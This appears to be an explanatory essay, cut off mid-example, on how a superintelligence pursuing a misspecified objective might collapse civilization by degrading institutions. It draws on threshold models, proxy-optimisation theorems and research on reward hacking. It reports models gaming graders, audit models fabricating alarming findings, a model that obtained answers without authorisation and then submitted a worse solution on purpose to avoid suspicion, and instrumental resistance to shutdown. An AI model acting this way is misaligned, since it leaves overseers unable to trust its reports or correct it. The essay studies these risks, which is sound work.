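# How a superintelligence with a misspecified objective could cause civilizational collapse by breaking down institutions

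## Superintelligence, misspecified objectives, institutions and collapse

Some researchers fear that an AI system far more capable than people could pursue an objective that leaves out much of what people need. Its activity could wear down the courts, markets, public offices and shared sources of information that a society depends on. If these institutions failed faster than people could repair them, and the failure spread and lasted, civilization would collapse.

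In this account, civilization could collapse without anyone intending harm and without the system defeating an army. This differs from deliberate misuse, where people use an AI system against other people. The account depends on several separate claims, some about machines and some about societies, and a good argument for one does not by itself support the others.

### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including planning and persuasion. A program that beats every chess player or writes better software than any engineer is not superintelligent if it cannot also negotiate a treaty or predict how a ministry will react to a new tax. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows the field's usual terminology, in which artificial general intelligence matches human abilities and artificial superintelligence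 exceeds them.

A misspecified objective is a goal that differs from what the system's designers or the public want. Sometimes the designers write down the wrong goal. For example, a hospital might tell a system to shorten its waiting list, which the system could do by removing patients without treating them. In other cases, the goal emerges in training without anyone writing it down. If human raters reward a system for answers they like, it can learn to please them when its designers wanted it to be accurate.

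An institution is a set of rules and roles that persists because most people expect others to follow it. Courts, money and elections are institutions in this sense. A court is an institution because people expect the loser of a case to pay, not because it has a courthouse.

Civilizational collapse is a rapid, large and lasting loss of a society's capacity to govern, produce and coordinate, whether or not humanity dies out. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reserve the stricter term "irreversible civilizational collapse" for cases where people permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable future. A society that fell apart and rebuilt itself over a century would meet only the first definition. The stricter definition carries a heavier burden of proof, since it is much harder to show that recovery could never happen than that it would be slow.

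People often confuse collapse with three other outcomes. One is extinction, which means that everyone dies, as in a pandemic that leaves no survivors even on remote islands. In a collapse, national grids, currencies and governments can fail while scattered farming communities carry on. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a separate argument for extinction because people live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

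Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence the outcomes that shape their lives. It could happen in a country where the shops are full and elections take place on time, if AI systems make every important decision and no vote or strike changes any of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a version in which the economy grows throughout. Takeover is the seizure of decisive power by AI systems against human opposition, for example by a system that gains control of a state's military networks and dictates terms to its government. Tax offices and power stations might still run well after a takeover, whereas a collapse may leave no human or machine in charge.

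### Why institutions hold

Most people follow rules because they expect others to follow them. Drivers keep to one side of the road because they expect oncoming drivers to keep to the other. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects her wholesaler to accept it, and depositors leave their savings in a bank as long as they expect other depositors to do the same. Police and courts punish people who break the rules, but they can deal with only a few offenders at a time. The officers themselves come to work partly because they expect their colleagues to come and the state to pay them. These expectations can change in days, even while the buildings, staff and statutes stay the same.

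In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave this kind of dependence a simple mathematical form. He considered choices between two actions where each person's costs and benefits depend on how many others choose each one. His running example was a riot, where each rioter's chance of arrest falls as more people join. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits to him of joining them exceed the costs. Granovetter meant the model to cover any choice of this type, and breaking a rule fits it well.

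In a hypothetical town, a hundred people owe a tax. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must stop paying before they will too, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 stops first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to stop. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred have stopped paying.

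If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the other ninety-nine stay the same, the first person still stops paying, but nobody in the town will follow a single evader, so the process ends with one person breaking the rule. The average threshold has moved only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first of his two crowds as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. Yet the crowds are almost identical, and he concluded that it is hazardous to infer people's dispositions from what a group ends up doing.

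If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at or below x, and r(t) is the share who have broken the rule by step t, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process settles where F(r) = r. Granovetter also considered a hundred people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 12, the process settles at about four rule-breakers, but if it is 13, practically everyone ends up breaking the rule, even though the average threshold is still 25.

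Visible order is therefore a poor guide to how near a breakdown is. Before the first evasion, an auditor would find a hundred paid-up taxpayers in each town, and a survey would show almost no difference in average attitudes. The outcome depends on the exact distribution of thresholds, which nobody observes directly. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling, whose models of residential segregation Granovetter adapted, suggested that the pattern might apply to many other cases, including bank runs, voting, political revolutions and obedience to traffic signals.

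The example gives such a sharp result partly because it unrealistically assumes that people always act once their threshold is reached and never before. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) replaces this exact trigger with a probability that rises smoothly as the number of rule-breakers approaches and passes a person's threshold. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is the threshold, L is the percentage already breaking the rule and m sets how closely people follow their thresholds. With m at 0.2, the milder of the two noise levels in the paper's main simulations, each of the two townspeople with a threshold of 2 has a 45 per cent chance of following a lone evader at the next step, so the gap that saved the second town now gives it little protection.

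Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness of this kind made group outcomes easier to predict, because chance acts can bridge small gaps in thresholds. They also found that a group with nobody willing to go first can still tip when someone acts out of character, and they suggest this may help explain why the Soviet collapse and the Arab Spring surprised people. An observer who knew everyone's thresholds could therefore forecast better than Granovetter's towns imply, but this doesn't help an observer who sees only compliance. Granovetter used constructed examples, and Macy and Evtushenko simulated agents, so neither article tests the model on a real breakdown. The models establish that order can fail suddenly without any large change in attitudes, but not how many real institutions are close to that point.

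An AI system could affect this process in two ways. Software agents that exploit a rule whenever doing so benefits them have a threshold of zero, because they will break it even if everyone else complies. Convincing claims that others are already cheating also make people believe there are more rule-breakers, which affects their decisions in the same way as real cheating would.

### The five links

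The pathway from a misspecified objective to collapse has five links:

1. Someone builds a superintelligent system. This is partly a matter of what is technically possible and partly a matter of choice, since a long enough halt in development would break the link.
2. The system's objective omits much of human welfare. The omission does harm only if pursuing the objective damages what it leaves out. A system that proved theorems on a fixed set of computers might ignore human welfare without hurting anyone.
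3. The system acts on a scale large enough to change how institutions work. For that it needs access to money, networks, offices or audiences, and people control much of that access.
4. Institutions lose function faster than people repair them. Courts clear backlogs, central banks lend to banks in a run, and legislatures rewrite laws that have gone wrong. The claim is that such repairs fall behind.
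5. The loss spreads from one institution to others, and it lasts. A tax office that fails in one country is a crisis there. It becomes a collapse only if it takes other institutions down with it and the society cannot restore them for a long time.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar chain, from a hazardous process through large-scale spread and failed intervention to a catastrophe from which people do not recover. They require a separate empirical or theoretical argument for every step. An impressive test result for a new AI model is relevant to link 1 but is not evidence for link 5. Evidence for link 5 could include a well-documented bank run, though that has nothing to do with what an AI system's objective contains.

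Modest doubts about each link also make a chain of this kind much less likely to hold. If each of five links has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has a 59 per cent chance. At 50 per cent per link, the figure drops to about 3 per cent. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the calculations only illustrate how much the result depends on whether a reader finds each link likely or merely conceivable.

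Superintelligence matters largely because of link 4. Less capable systems with badly chosen objectives can also damage institutions, as can companies and governments, but people usually notice eventually and fix some of the damage. A system better than any human at planning and persuasion might cause damage faster than people could understand it, or might obstruct the repair. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related worry, that the consequential capabilities of AI systems could grow faster than the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. They caution that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap between them may still leave an adequate safety margin, while a constant gap may already be dangerous.

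### Where the idea comes from

The worry in link 2 dates back to at least 1960, when Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, cautioned against entrusting machines with purposes that depart from human intentions, as Kasirzadeh recounts. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the makers of the first superintelligence might by mistake "give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* joined two theses: that almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, and that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. His best-known example is a machine told to make paperclips that uses up everything, including people, to make more. In such scenarios, institutions disappear because the people in them do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slower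 failure in 2019, in which society gets better and better at hitting measured targets that drift away from what people care about. From 2024 on, several writers developed slower routes at greater length. Kasirzadeh distinguished "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions build up, from "decisive" risk, and Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose their influence without any AI system trying to seize it. The institutional route combines Bostrom's superintelligence with the kind of damage the later writers describe. The combination is awkward because Bostrom's argument does not need institutions to decay and the later arguments do not need a superintelligence.

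### How capable AI systems are now

The best-known measure of progress towards link 1 comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. As Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would take to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. At the start of 2026 the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the next version reached roughly twelve hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving fast and had become harder to measure. Their update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities kept growing exponentially, according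 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. The doubling time is more certain than the individual horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

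Work that calls for judgment has proved harder for the models. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Everyday research inside companies is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Persuasion and long-range planning among people who push back, the abilities that matter most for institutions, differ even more from METR's software tasks.

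Forecasters nevertheless expect the first link to hold soon, mainly because AI now speeds up AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. They all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which comes close to superintelligence as defined above. The speed-up surprised them, because less than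 three months earlier the chance of such a pace by November 2026 was below 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. Their surprise is a reason to take the acceleration seriously but not to rely too heavily on the model.

On link 1, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Researchers, human or automated, need computing power to run experiments, and Davidson thinks a shortage of it could still slow them down after automation is complete.

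## Why an optimiser degrades what its objective leaves out

Link 2 of the pathway depends on the claim that pursuing an incomplete objective will damage what the objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, this damage eventually occurs and has no limit.

### The theorem

In one model, a machine acts for a person who cares about several attributes of the world. More of any attribute is better, but resources are finite, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The person can't write down everything that matters, so the machine gets a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the person's values that includes only some of the attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

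Suppose a society has measured output a and unmeasured public trust b. The true value of its situation is ln a + ln b, so each further unit of output or trust adds less than the one before, and losing nearly all of either is disastrous. Resources limit a + b to 10. The society begins with 2 units of each, which leaves 6 units of resources idle, and a machine starts to raise a.

| | Output (a) | Trust (b) | True value |
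|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Idle resources used up | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| Machine draws on trust | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Machine continues | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| Best possible split | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |

The machine uses the idle resources first, which doubles value without reducing trust. After that, it can raise output only by using up trust. Value begins to fall at once, but it stays above its starting level until trust has dropped to about 0.42. Until then, anyone who compares the present with the starting point will call the machine a success, even though value is falling. Output rises throughout. The machine's last step in the table adds less than 1 per cent to output and destroys more value than the idle resources had created.

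Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the machine eventually pushes true value below any given level u, whichever attributes the proxy mentions. First, an omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Second, for every u, the states with C ≤ 0 and U ≥ u must form a compact set, where U is true value and C is the cost of a state, with C ≤ 0 for states that resources allow. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads either to a state that resources don't allow or to one worth less than u. They also show that if the set isn't compact for some u, it is possible to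 construct an incomplete proxy that a machine can maximise while value keeps returning to u or above.

Diminishing returns are one way to meet the requirement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂s)/(∂C/∂s), the value gained per unit of resources spent on it. If every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, the set is compact, given some technical assumptions. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/a for output and 1/b for trust. At (9.9, 0.1), spending on trust adds value 99 times as fast as spending on output, but the machine still moves resources from trust to output.

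They also apply the model to a recommender system, software that picks posts or videos for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. If the proxy includes only two of these four, optimising it eventually pushes total value below its starting level, whichever two they are.

### Conditions a society might not meet

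The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which summarises the referees' opinions, includes a concern about how well the results apply to real settings. Several of the paper's assumptions could fail in a real society.

One is the low floor. If trust in the example could not fall below 1, the machine would stop at (9, 1), where value is 2.20, which is below the peak but well above the starting level of 1.39. The philosopher Sven Neth makes this objection in *Against Proxy Optimization*, and adds that compactness rules out any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get. He thinks such limits are reasonable and that proxies can do harm even where they exist. He therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every attainable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today.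 Under this condition, a machine that maximises the proxy leaves people worse off than at the start, though not without limit. This version suits a society better because it depends on whether any amount of output would make up for having no public trust at all, which people can discuss.

The model also treats attributes only as competing for the same resources, whereas trust helps to produce output. Firms lend, hire and sign contracts more cheaply where people expect others to keep their word. Suppose that output in the example can never exceed four times the level of trust. A machine that maximises output now stops at 8 units of output and 2 of trust, because reducing trust further would also reduce output. This dependence is probably the most important way a real society could avoid the theorem's result. But trust is protected only while output depends on it, and only as much trust is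 preserved as output needs, which is less than the 5 units that would be best for people.

The model also includes no one who opposes the optimiser. In practice, rival firms, regulators and voters act on the same attributes as an AI system, and they may restore what it depletes. They also disagree about what matters, while the model has one person with one measure of value. Finally, as Neth points out, the theorem describes where the process ends but does not give its duration. A weak optimiser might spend decades in the part of the process where everyone gains. A superintelligence would presumably get further through the process, and faster.

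### The remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up help. One is to have the machine keep every omitted attribute at its current value. In the example, it would then use the idle resources and stop at (8, 2), and any gain in the proxy would be a real gain. But the list of attributes to hold fixed is long and partly unknown, since designers with a complete list would not have needed a proxy.

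The other change lets the person step in at regular intervals to replace the proxy or switch the machine off. This isn't enough by itself, because a machine that might destroy a great deal of trust for a tiny gain in output is so dangerous that the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine gives up an omitted attribute only when doing so raises the proxy. The person can then choose a proxy of the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the moment, and small increases in that proxy will raise true value. At (8, 2), the sensitivity of trust is 1/2 and that of output is 1/8, so the person should tell the machine to raise trust. At (5, 5), the two sensitivities are equal and the person should stop. If the machine also holds the other attributes fixed, repeated changes of proxy lead to the best possible state.

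This remedy works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere when they try to change its proxy. A superintelligence might meet neither condition. Neth's more basic objection is that the person must know the sensitivity of every attribute, although people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters.

Another option is to limit how hard a system optimises, an approach that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces through several earlier papers. A machine that stopped at an output of 8 would have done only good. As a practical version, Neth suggests running the optimiser until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping to build a better proxy. People would need to know only whether life is improving or deteriorating. In the example, though, things start getting worse at (8, 2), when value is twice its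 starting level and the only published figure is still rising. Neth also notes that the approach assumes the system will let people switch it off.

### Other ways a measure fails

Omission is one cause of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimise it as a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the causes into four types:

- **Regressional.** A measure reflects the goal plus some luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. A club that signs the striker with the best single season will usually see him do less well in the next.
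- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Watering a houseplant more often helps until the roots rot.
- **Causal.** The measure and the goal go together without the measure causing the goal. Umbrellas are a good sign of rain, but handing them out won't end a drought.
- **Adversarial.** Others learn what the measure is and exploit it, as when website owners fill their pages with search terms to climb the rankings.

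Better data can reduce the regressional kind, but greater capability probably makes the extremal and adversarial kinds worse, since a stronger optimiser reaches stranger states and finds more loopholes. Neth cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a system optimised a simplified model of what its designers wanted. The real quality of its output rose and then fell, much as value does in the example.

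A proxy can also fail by rewarding something it should ignore. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to a goal. The agent gets a large reward for reaching the goal, but must then wait a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being in the intermediate state, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there permanently. Similarly, a fundraising system given a little credit for money in the bank, as a sign of progress, might never spend any.

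### Instrumental goals

A system might pursue some goals that nobody rewards because they help with almost any other goal. These are called instrumental goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced systems with very different purposes would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their objectives from changing. For example, a system can't prove theorems or make paperclips after someone has switched it off. Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence*. It strengthens the case that an optimiser degrades what its objective leaves out, because a system would have reason to compete with people for resources and to resist the corrections that the remedies depend on. It might also resist any court or regulator with the power to stop it.

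In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of part of this argument. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions (rules that assign a score to each state) make it optimal for an agent to keep more options open. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four scores are drawn independently from the same distribution, one of those three states has the highest score in three cases out of four. If staying on offered 99 states instead of three, it would be the best choice in 99 cases out of 100.

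The theorem relies on a count of possible reward functions, but developers don't pick theirs at random. It also describes agents that act optimally, and a trained neural network may have habits that no simple reward function captures. An agent can also keep its options open without hurting anyone. Predicting conflict with people requires showing that the agent's options come at the expense of theirs, and that taking them has fewer drawbacks for the agent than cooperating. Omohundro's version has a similar gap, since a system with a small task and a close deadline gains little from extra resources.

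There is also some reason to doubt that training would produce a system that hides a long-term goal of its own. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares such a schemer with a model that pursues whatever training rewards. Both have one goal that works in every situation, but the schemer also has to reason about when to stop pleasing its trainers. Because it never needs that reasoning during training, it might lose it and become a model that seeks reward for its own sake.

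### Reward hacking and reward-seeking in current models

Developers now train leading models partly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, an automated grader scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a proxy for good work. A model is reward hacking when it scores well on a training or task measure without doing what that measure was meant to assess.

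*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested for this with four games, each with a deliberate loophole, such as a flawed metric or a chance for the model to grade itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to cheat. Rosu and Wang (2026) met the same problem in safety research. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, or for detecting planted behaviours, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and mixed in harmless models to discourage false alarms. The small model they trained this way scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for a much stronger model. Changing the proxy worked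 because they noticed the problem and could start again.

A model can reward hack out of habit, without any representation of a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a more general tendency, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

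They solved this by changing what the model believes about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. Telling the model in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve the claim or realise it was being tested. They then gave both copies the same tasks and measured how differently the copies behaved.

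Højmark and colleagues applied this to snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. An early snapshot broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as double quotation marks, over those of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, its behaviour changed comparatively little between snapshots. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests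 raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

These are large effects, though the o3 results come from one training run, and safety training might have reduced them. The documents also affected behaviour unrelated to the grader, since both versions made the early snapshot more honest. The finding may not generalise. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this type of training, and found no such effect.

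Models other than o3 show the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI found that by the end of capabilities-focused training, models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about tests and graders that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being evaluated. Models also don't always write this reasoning down. In tests for reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent.

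Researchers have begun to explain why training would favour this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses ideas from population genetics to predict how common a behaviour will become, based on how often the model showed it before reinforcement learning and how much reward it brought. The report compares predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. Such growth can be fast. If a behaviour appears in one attempt in a thousand and its odds double with each round of training, it appears in about half of attempts after ten rounds.

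Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more formal account, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests this method on several training set-ups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, while a trick for passing one kind of coding test helps only on that test. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the outset. If this is right, the broad training that developers would need for a superintelligence would also encourage it to aim at the measure it is graded on.

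Selection can also favour good behaviour. OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being. Although only a small share of the training data targeted these traits, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*. The Beam developers found that changes to the reward suppressed misbehaviour about as much as they had predicted. Both results count against the idea that reinforcement learning inevitably produces bad objectives. But Højmark and colleagues warn that training may teach a reward-seeker only what graders now want, and that such a model could do well on alignment tests while behaving badly where no one is checking. Higher benchmark scores therefore cannot show whether a model has acquired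 good traits or only learned what graders want.

### Would a superintelligence fail in the same way?

All of this evidence comes from systems that people can still correct, and it might not carry over to a superintelligence. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes current misalignment as "bounded", meaning that when a model fails at a task, the failure is related to the task. The model might follow an instruction literally and miss its point, or ignore common-sense limits while trying to complete the task. Models generally don't pretend to work on a task while pursuing an unrelated goal.

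Barak thinks this makes oversight much easier. If models have no secret agenda in common, a developer can use one to monitor another without fearing that they will collude, and adding monitors raises the chance of catching a failure. The monitor can even be the more capable model. He also doubts that models are simply too weak to scheme. When an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so models can already carry out long plans. He grants that scheming may still emerge, that testing for it will get harder, and that bounded misalignment could do great harm in high-stakes uses. He guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will be a combination of many failures. As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, he expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink from one generation to the next, and he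 is optimistic that developers can make it shrink.

Barak's argument weakens the case for expecting a takeover more than the case for expecting institutional decay. The machine that reduces trust to raise output is misaligned only in his bounded sense. It does the task people set, has no hidden aim, and would pass any inspection for scheming. Bounded misalignment does make the remedies more likely to work, since a system without a conflicting agenda is less likely to resist when people change its proxy. But people still need to learn that something is wrong, and monitors can mislead them without colluding. A reward-seeking monitor reports whatever its grader rewards. Rosu and Wang's early auditors exaggerated problems for that reason, and a grader that rewarded clean reports could lead monitors to understate them.

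It is also uncertain whether very capable systems will pursue any objective consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) breaks down models' errors as error = bias² + variance, where bias is the consistent part, such as giving the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The paper calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which ranges from 0 if every mistake is consistent to 1 if mistakes are entirely random.

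The researchers tested models including Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software bug fixes and safety tests. They generally sampled at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This held even between attempts at the same question, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on hard ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimises a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

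Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence against the idea that a superintelligence would be a perfect optimiser. But they measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while both bias and variance shrink. They also tested models from 2025, and newer models can finish much longer tasks, at least in METR's software tests. Averaging several attempts reduced variance in the study, as theory predicts, but a system that acts in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

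More importantly, the tasks in the study had clear right answers, so the objective was sound. Hägele and colleagues split bias into the model's failure to achieve its training objective and that objective's failure to capture what people intended. They write that greater capability should reduce variance and the first kind of bias but not the second, which would then make up most of the error. Their study therefore doesn't refute link 2, and they argue that it makes research on misspecified goals and reward hacking relatively more important.

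Consistent errors also matter more than random ones across an institution's many decisions, because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose an AI system sets welfare payments, and each decision contains a consistent error of 1 and a random error with a standard deviation of 10. For a single payment, the random error accounts for 99 per cent of the average squared error (100 out of 101). For the average of 10,000 payments with independent random errors, the random contribution falls to 0.01 and the consistent error accounts for 99 per cent. A finance ministry looking at the average would therefore see almost only the consistent error. Individual claimants would still suffer from the random errors, because overpaying one family doesn't compensate another that was underpaid.

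## When institutions are run on measured targets

Public bodies used measured targets long before they could give them to AI systems. Police chiefs track reported crime, and finance ministries track spending on benefits. The first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a future in which AI makes such targets much easier to hit, and the effort of hitting them gradually crowds out the work they were meant to measure.

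### How the measure takes over

Christiano gives the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for a candidate, Alice. Someone can do this by trying many messages and keeping whichever works. Trial and error can't be used to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nothing that happens soon afterwards will show whether the help was any good. Christiano sees the same gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between making people richer on paper and giving them more control over resources. Machine learning widens the gap because training takes a great deal of feedback and, as Clarke points out in *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, developers can collect far more of it on goals that are easy to measure.

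Institutions adopt measurable goals because their real purposes are hard to measure. The newsletter Silicon Continent observes that a drug dealer can judge his business by its profits, but a police force has no comparable figure for public safety. Christiano treats even profit as a proxy for the value a company delivers to consumers. For a while the proxies work well. Firms earn more mainly by making better products, and Clarke expects most people to become much richer than they are today.

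After the easy improvements run out, the proxies diverge from the purposes they stand for, much as the theorem on omitted attributes predicts. Christiano expects companies eventually to profit by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, and even committing extortion and theft. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures, and legislators would pass laws designed to look like solutions. Investors who tried to do good with their gains would have advisers skilled at convincing them that they had succeeded.

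People will notice some of this and respond with better measures and new restrictions. Christiano thinks this works only for a time. As the systems grow more complicated, people can no longer work out the next correction unaided, so they give that job to AI as well, and the correcting systems also need measurable targets. Growth, crime rates and reported life satisfaction would all look excellent because AI systems would be working to improve those figures. People would have few other ways to find out how things stood. A country that opted out of using these systems would fall behind its competitors. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

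The early steps in this scenario can happen without AI. Laurel Eckhouse studied Compstat, a management system that holds police commanders to account for their crime figures. Her model shows how such monitoring can lead officers who care about the public interest to spend their time on work that doesn't serve it. Outsiders struggle to detect manipulated crime statistics because they see only the altered numbers. To look for manipulation, Eckhouse used a difference in how police record crimes: departments can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded", meaning that no crime occurred, but can't do this with other violent crimes.

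The later steps are more doubtful. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* gives a counterexample from the early days of computing, in which people with a strong new optimiser noticed that its answers were bad and stopped using them. George Dantzig, who invented a powerful optimisation method in the 1940s, decided to let a computer choose his diet and told his wife to serve whatever it recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list and got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a diet by common sense.

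Dantzig could tell at a glance that the computer's diet was wrong because he already knew what a meal looked like. A minister who reads that crime has fallen by a tenth has no independent view of how much crime there is. How well Christiano's argument applies to an institution therefore depends on whether anyone can still directly observe what the figures are supposed to measure.

### A benefits office

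Suppose a benefits office pays 100,000 households, and 2,000 of the claims are fraudulent. A minister tells the office to cut recorded fraud, meaning the fraud that inspectors find among claims being paid. The office buys an ordinary system that scores each claim by its resemblance to past fraud and flags those with high scores. The office stops paying the flagged claims, which include 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

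| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Payment stopped | 1,600 | 4,900 |
| Payment continues | 400 | 93,100 |

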